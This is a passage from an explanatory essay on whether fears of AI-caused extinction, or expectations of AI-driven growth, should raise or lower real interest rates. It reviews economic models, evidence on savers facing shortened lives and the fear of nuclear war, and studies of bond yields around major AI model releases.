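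and r rises by 1 point.

Worse disasters lower the interest rate further, as long as someone survives. By the same arithmetic, a 1% chance that consumption falls by 90% would lower r by 69 percentage points. That figure is absurd, and it comes from applying a constant γ to losses far outside anything people have experienced. But the effect does stop abruptly at extinction, because no impoverished survivors are left who want the money.

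Most fears about AI include both extinction and survivable losses. If each catastrophe either kills everyone or halves consumption, and γ is 2, the two effects on interest rates cancel when three-quarters of catastrophes are extinctions. Below that share, a greater risk of catastrophe lowers interest rates. The break-even share is a half at γ = 1 and fifteen-sixteenths at γ = 4.

Common estimates of AI risk are hard to put into the yield formula because they can combine outcomes that affect interest rates differently. The 2023 draft cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance of a very bad outcome from human-level AI. The question grouped human extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". If people lost control of their future and were poorer but kept their savings, the prospect would tend to lower r. If an AI system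 seized everything they owned, their bonds would be worthless to them even though they were alive, so the effect would resemble that of extinction.

The calculation for partial disasters also assumes that the government pays its debts. In the example of halved consumption, a bond that repaid only a quarter of what it promised would be worth as much in the disaster as in normal times, so its yield would not change. If it repaid less, its yield would rise, but part of that yield would compensate investors for default rather than reflect a higher risk-free rate.

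### Whether frightened investors would move the market

Even a risk of extinction affects interest rates only if investors notice it. Chow and colleagues concede that rates wouldn't react if everyone were completely short-sighted, but argue that they would if traders in financial markets looked ahead, however short-sighted households were.

Investors may also have considered the risk and dismissed it. This would be consistent with the theory, because the δ in the Ramsey rule reflects the risk investors believe they face. But if they were wrong to dismiss it, estimates of the actual risk based on bond yields would be wrong too.

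Traders usually correct a wrong price because they profit from doing so. Someone who thinks rates are too low can sell borrowed bonds and, if rates rise, buy them back at a lower price. In the forum post's example, a fund of long-dated inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value if yields rose by 3 percentage points. But a trader who is right about extinction benefits only if other investors come to agree with her while there is still time to spend the money, and if extinction comes without warning, the trade will have lost her money.

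Chow and colleagues recognise this problem but answer that it arises only if AI takes over very suddenly and markets fail to anticipate it. They also suggest getting around it by borrowing and spending the money now. Suppose a person sees a 50% chance that humanity dies out next year, and otherwise expects the same income as this year. If she borrows $10 at zero interest, her expected repayment is $5, and she should keep borrowing unless the interest rate is at least 100%. This works even if no one else ever changes their mind. The post suggests spending the money on AI safety.

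Someone who fears an AI catastrophe has reason to spend earlier, but she won't necessarily move the market. A trader who expects a financial profit can raise money from others and bet far more than she owns, while someone who gains only by spending early is limited to what she can borrow and usefully spend. She also can't borrow as cheaply as a government. If she fears a 1% annual risk of catastrophe and a bank charges her 3 percentage points more than the government pays, the loan is a bad deal. People with savings can still spend them without a lender, so some pressure on interest rates remains, but it depends on many people sharing the same fear.

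Some savers may plan only for the futures in which they survive, reasoning that no preparation will help if humanity goes extinct and that they will regret having spent everything if it doesn't. An investor who maximises expected utility already takes the surviving futures into account, because the factor 1 − δ gives them their full probability. A saver who plans only for those futures acts as though δ were zero, and if everyone did so, the risk of extinction would leave r unchanged.

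As long as humanity survives, wealth also shifts towards people who didn't expect a catastrophe. Suppose γ = 1 and two groups start out spending equal amounts. One expects a 2% annual hazard, the other expects none, and neither changes its mind. The interest rate then includes the average of their hazards, weighted by spending, which starts at 1%. The fearful group spends its wealth faster, so after 35 years its share of spending has fallen from a half to a third, and the hazard included in the interest rate has fallen to about 0.7%.

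The fourth step assumes that consumption follows the same path however much people save. In reality, people can save less by building fewer factories and houses. Consumption then jumps and grows more slowly afterwards, and the lower g offsets part of the rise in δ. The return on capital rises only as capital becomes scarcer. With a capital share of 36% and depreciation of 2.5% a year, capital would have to fall about a quarter below its previous path for a 1% extinction hazard to raise its return by a full percentage point. Long-term bond yields would rise sooner, because they depend on expected future short-term rates.

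*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) uses those production figures in a model where people expect 30% growth at an unknown date. In the version closest to Chow et al.'s argument, households begin to consume their capital, and total saving is negative for the first 5 to 12 years. One-year rates barely move, from about 2.8% to 3.1%. Thirty-year rates reach 5.7% or 7.2%, depending on which forecast of AI's arrival the households believe. This version includes growth but not extinction, though capital would adjust to a fear of extinction in much the same way.

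### When AI moves income between households

In the calculations so far, a boom or a disaster affects everyone in the same way. AI might instead shift income from workers' wages to the owners of AI systems. Savers would then care which group they would be in, and this can raise or lower interest rates.

In the main version of Maresca's 2025 model, AI replaces all human labour when it arrives, and households receive shares of the new AI labour in proportion to the capital they own at that moment. Households therefore compete to accumulate capital beforehand. One-year interest rates rise to about 10% or 16%, depending on the forecast of when AI arrives, and 30-year rates rise to just over 12%.

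People in Maresca's model save more, starting at around 80% of output, which Maresca acknowledges is extreme. They save to compete for AI labour, which goes to owners of capital. Because they all save equally, none gains an advantage, and all would be better off if they could agree to stop competing. More saving would normally lower interest rates, but bonds in this model give their owners no claim on AI labour, so they must pay a much higher return to compete with capital.

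The result depends heavily on that assumption. If bonds counted as wealth in the same way as capital, they would need to pay only what capital earns, which falls as people accumulate more capital. The race would then tend to lower interest rates. Maresca explicitly leaves out extinction. Including it would put δ back into the interest rate but also reduce the value of winning the race.

Maresca's later paper, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), reaches the opposite conclusion. In it, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares, rises from 6% to more than 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity.

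In Andrews and Farboodi's account, AI moves wealth towards people who invest in risky assets. The people whose choices set the price of safe bonds may miss those gains and may also lose wages. The g in the Ramsey rule is then the growth rate of their consumption rather than the economy's. If their consumption shrinks by 1% a year while output grows by 11%, then with ρ = 1% and γ = 1 the interest rate is zero.

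This mechanism does not involve extinction either. An extinction risk would still add δ to r, because extinction would kill the bondholders along with everyone else. But a low rate would no longer rule out that risk, because a further 1-point fall in the bondholders' consumption growth would offset a 1% extinction hazard. Andrews and Farboodi also describe a model by Ricardo Caballero in which the gains from AI go to rich households that save a large share of them, which lowers interest rates without anyone having to become poorer.

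*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) is mainly about shares, but it also considers extinction. AI agents generated the paper from Chen's outline, except for the preface and most of one appendix. In the model, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household ends up with a quarter less. Shares in AI companies do well after a leap, so people buy them as partial insurance. If the chance of a leap is 1% a year, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3 times. Because insurance has no value to people who have died, these multiples fall to 20.5 and 12.0 if a fifth of the leaps cause extinction.

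At the model's γ of 4, a household that has lost a quarter of its consumption values an extra unit of consumption about 3.2 times as much as before. A 1% annual chance of a leap that causes this loss lowers the risk-free rate by about 2.1 points, or by 1.5 points if a fifth of the leaps cause extinction instead. The rate would rise only if more than about two-thirds of the leaps caused extinction.

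Chen's preface lists errors that remain in the paper, two of which concern extinction. One proposition, about when households would choose to block AI, is false unless extinction is left out. The agents also set consumption after extinction to zero, but Chen thinks leaving it undefined would be cleaner. A living person with zero consumption would place an infinite value on one more unit, which would reverse the effect on interest rates. The share prices are unaffected because the agents counted payments after extinction as worthless.

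## Evidence from savers and bond markets

Yaari's model predicts that a saver without annuities who learns that she will probably die sooner will put less weight on later years. Economists can check this prediction, and several studies have followed people whose life expectancy changed for reasons unrelated to their finances. There is less evidence on the fear of extinction, and the evidence from bond markets concerns AI news in general.

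### Savers who expect shorter lives

Antiretroviral drugs slow the progression of AIDS. Malawi, where the epidemic was severe, made them free in 2003, according to the American Economic Association, but they became available in some places earlier than others. Baranov and Kohler (2018), in *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment in Malawi*, used these differences in timing to estimate how treatment affected saving. Where the drugs became available, people saved more, spent more on education and kept their children in school longer.

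In the working-paper version, the effect was strongest among people without HIV, whose health the drugs can't have improved. Baranov and Kohler also rule out that these people were spending less time nursing sick relatives, and attribute the change to a lower perceived risk of dying. So this is evidence about beliefs, which a test of the theory requires. The effect could have gone the other way, since a longer life gives people more years to save for but also more years in which to earn.

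Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disease, allows a sharper comparison. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey, in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (2013), compared people who started with the same risk and then learned, from a test or early symptoms, whether they were carriers. Carriers completed less education and job training. The estimates imply that a 10% longer life expectancy raises college attendance by about 4%. Part of this effect may come from the years of disability before death, which also lower the return on a degree.

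Most people get no such news and have to guess. In *YOLO: Mortality Beliefs and Household Finance Puzzles* (2019), Rawley Heimer, Kristian Myrseth and Raphael Schoenle found that young Americans underestimate their chances of survival and old ones overestimate them. When they replaced the actuarial tables in a standard life-cycle model with these beliefs, the young saved 26% less and retirees ran down their wealth 27% more slowly. Those percentages come from the model, but in survey data people's beliefs also correlated with how much they saved. The result for retirees is relevant to the puzzle Yaari started from.

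These studies don't show what happens to the interest rate. One person who stops saving does not change r, and neither does a whole country if it is small and its savers can invest abroad. Beliefs affect bond yields roughly in proportion to the money behind them, and these studies did not sample the people who manage large bond portfolios. The studies also measure responses to μ, not δ. A parent who expects to die young may keep saving for her children, but she has no reason to save for them if she expects them to die too. On the other hand, a doctor's diagnosis is much easier to believe than a forecast of human extinction.

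### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

The Cold War is the nearest thing to a historical test. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), the economist Joel Slemrod compared American saving with the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moves closer to midnight when its editors think the danger has grown. Americans saved less when the clock was closer to midnight. In 1990, Slemrod found that private saving was also lower in countries where more people thought a world war likely. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993), which he wrote with the political scientist Bruce Russett, used survey answers from individual Americans and linked lower expectations of nuclear war to higher saving.

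All three results are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are correlations. The clock had moved only eleven times by 1986, so anything else that changed American saving in the same years could have produced the first result. Countries that feared war also differed in many other ways.

Fear of a partial disaster would raise saving, so if fear did cause the lower saving, people must have expected either to die or to find their savings worthless afterwards.

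### Growth expectations and real rates

Chow and colleagues also provide evidence on the other half of their argument, that faster expected growth raises real interest rates. Earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship, but they mostly calculated real rates by subtracting a statistical estimate of expected inflation from ordinary bond yields, and errors in that estimate can hide a relationship that exists.

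The 2023 draft avoids this problem in two ways. It uses yields on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, which don't require a guess about expected inflation. For a wider sample of 89 countries over about 30 years, it subtracts professional forecasters' long-term inflation forecasts from nominal yields. Real rates rise with expected growth in both sets of data. To get closer to cause and effect, the draft also examines how real rates respond to unexpected news about valuable patents, with the same result. The June 2026 version again finds that, across countries, real rates are positively related to both expected growth and the growth that followed.

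Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The American inflation-linked bond data start in 1999 and the draft's data stop in 2022. Only four year-end observations therefore have 20 full years of later growth to compare with, and those four periods overlap almost entirely. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the data points are not independent. Most of the support comes from the survey data.

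More importantly for extinction, these regressions test only the γg term in r = ρ + δ + γg, not δ. They also cover variation in growth of a few percentage points at most, so applying them to growth of 30% a year means extrapolating far beyond the data.

### Bond yields around AI releases

Another approach is to measure how bond yields move around news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi examine US government bond yields around 30 dates on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If such releases make investors expect transformative AI sooner, long-term yields should rise under the simple theory.

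Bond yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. Most of the fall came in the 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because news of it had already spread. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

Yields move all the time, so the difficulty is to show that this was not chance. Andrews and Farboodi use three tests:

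- The permutation test draws 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and checks how often yields moved as much. It assumes that labs' release dates within a year are as good as random.
- The time-shift test keeps the real dates and slides the yield data backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. It allows labs to react to each other's releases, but it needs so much later data that it has to leave out everything released after early July 2025.
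- The rank-correlation test asks whether yields fell more around the releases that did more to shorten forecasts of AI's arrival.

The forecasts come from Metaculus, a website where users predict when the first "general" AI system will appear. The median predicted date moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. The table gives p-values, corrected for the number of bonds tested. A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this extreme if the releases had no effect.

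| Releases and test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30, time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that shortened forecasts, permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 that shortened forecasts, time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that lengthened forecasts, permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 that lengthened forecasts, time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |
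| All 30, rank correlation with forecasts | 0.003 | 0.441 |

The evidence is fairly good in the shorter window. In the longer one, only the permutation test on the 17 "faster" releases passes the usual 5% threshold. Longer windows include more unrelated news, so weaker results are unsurprising, but those results leave it unclear how long the effect lasts.

A significant result for one group but not the other doesn't show that the groups differ. The rank correlation is better evidence of a difference. For ten-year inflation-linked bonds, it is 0.61 in the shorter window, which is a strong relationship, and 0.22 in the longer one.

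The pattern does not depend on any single release, including GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Excluding some pairs or trios of dates makes the results statistically insignificant, though yields still fall. At long maturities, the declines around the "faster" releases remain when Andrews and Farboodi control for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

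### What the fall in yields could mean

Taken literally, lower yields mean that investors came to expect slower growth, or thought extinction less likely, just as AI was improving faster than forecasters had expected. Andrews and Farboodi check part of this interpretation by comparing ordinary bonds with inflation-linked ones.

Suppose an ordinary bond sells for 50 and an inflation-linked bond that matures on the same day sells for 70. Investors then learn of a 10% chance that everyone will die before that day. Both bonds would be worthless if that happened, so their prices fall by 10%, to 45 and 63, and the ratio between them stays at 5 to 7. A change in the probability of extinction alone can't change the ratio. The same is true of a change in the probability of a post-scarcity world in which nobody needs money.

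The ratio did change, with ordinary bonds becoming more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones. This change was marginally significant starting at the nine-year maturity and more significant at longer ones. Beliefs about extreme outcomes therefore can't be the whole explanation. Lower expected inflation would produce this change, and a change in how easily investors can trade inflation-linked bonds might too. Beliefs about extinction may also have shifted, since the test only rejects them as the sole cause.

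Andrews and Farboodi estimate how much beliefs would have to change, using the real rates that bond prices imply for years more than a decade away. The average release lowered these rates by about 0.098 percentage points. Under the Ramsey rule, this means that the perceived annual chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.098 points if nothing else changed. If only expected growth changed, it fell by 0.049 points, because at γ = 2 each point of growth changes the rate by two points. Greater uncertainty about growth would also lower rates, but it seems to have played little part.

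The 0.098 points are not an estimate of the change in δ, because the model's "extreme outcome" includes post-scarcity as well as extinction. A fall could mean that investors became less afraid of extinction or less hopeful about post-scarcity.

The literal reading is harder to believe when the releases are added up. Thirty releases imply that the annual chance of an extreme outcome fell by 2.93 percentage points in total, so it must have started at least that high. That amounts to a 59% chance over 30 years, and it is hard to imagine bond investors believing that in November 2022. The alternative is that expected annual growth fell by 1.47 percentage points, which would be most of the growth that rich countries usually have. Andrews and Farboodi find the numbers surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

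So they turn to other explanations. Two are already familiar from the theory. AI may enrich people other than those who set the price of safe bonds, or it may enrich people who save most of what they gain. A third, from Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron, is that if AI raises growth, it also raises tax revenue, which makes US debt safer. But the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which counts against this explanation. Firms' demand for investment can't explain the result, since better prospects for AI should make firms borrow more and push rates up.

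None of these explains why yields fell after "faster" releases but didn't rise after "slower" ones. The "slower" releases may not have been bad news about AI progress. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the "slower" releases and 1.3 around the "faster" ones.

### Open and closed models

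Nearly all the models in this kind of study are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) private. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) adds open models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and others, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases.

| Change in 30-year yield, in percentage points | Ordinary bonds | Inflation-linked bonds |
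|---|---|---|
| After closed releases | −0.13 to −0.18 | −0.07 to −0.10 |
| After open releases | +0.11 to +0.15 | +0.07 to +0.09 |
| Difference | 0.27 to 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.18 |

When all 47 releases are taken together, the effect is close to zero. The statistical evidence is stronger for a difference between the two kinds of release than for the rise after open releases, which Björkegren can't distinguish from the general trend in some tests.

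This difference complicates attempts to infer beliefs about doom or abundance from the bond market. Open and closed models use much the same technology, and forecasts of general AI shifted by similar amounts around releases of both. Open models tend to be weaker, and many are Chinese, but neither fact explains the difference. Perhaps investors expect open models to lead more firms to borrow and invest, or expect the gains to go to different people. Björkegren also acknowledges that the release dates may coincide with market movements that had other causes.

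Andrews and Farboodi also add 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open. Yields still fall around the releases that shortened forecasts, but the result is less statistically significant.

### The rise in real rates

Real interest rates rose over the same years. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch 2026) gives four estimates of the U.S. natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. The estimates rose by 0.96 to 1.47 percentage points from their lows in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025, with most of the rise before 2024.

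Christensen and Rudebusch add up the changes in the natural rate over the three days around each piece of relevant news. The rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around 26 AI releases. It rose by a total of 0.17 to 0.34 points around 52 dates with news about government borrowing, which is about a fifth of the total rise and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The rate also fell around Federal Reserve meetings, so investors were not waiting for those meetings to react. Christensen and Rudebusch call the overall rise a puzzle. Their method would miss beliefs that spread gradually, through company reports or people's own use of AI, and beliefs about extinction might well spread that way.

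Their estimates also show that a large part of a yield can be unrelated to expected rates. In the windows around AI releases, the real yield implied by inflation-linked bonds for five to ten years ahead fell by about 0.6 percentage points in total. The natural rate for the same years, which excludes the extra return investors demand for holding long-term bonds, fell by less than half as much.

AI can affect interest rates in ways that don't depend on anyone worrying about extinction, and economists disagree about whether these effects should raise or lower rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects AI to raise the natural rate, because firms will need capital to use the technology and households will save less if they expect higher wages. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, thinks AI will hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates. *How is AI influencing interest rates?*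 (Horwich 2026), an article for the Minneapolis Fed, reports that data-centre construction is pushing rates up but that weak housing investment is offsetting it for now.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish called long-term real rates low in January 2023, when 30-year inflation-linked Treasury bonds yielded about 1.5%. By September 2025 the yield had risen to about 2.5%, still below the 2.8% that the forum post's model gives with no prospect of transformative AI, and far below the model's baseline of 5.9%.

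The extra point does not by itself imply a 1% annual hazard of extinction, because at γ = 2 half a point of extra expected growth would have the same effect, as would a higher premium for holding long-term bonds. The level of the yield is no easier to interpret. With γ = 1, a yield of 2.5% fits investors who expect growth of 2%, have a time preference of 0.5% and see no risk of extinction. It fits equally well with investors who expect growth of 1.5%, have no time preference and put δ at 1% a year.
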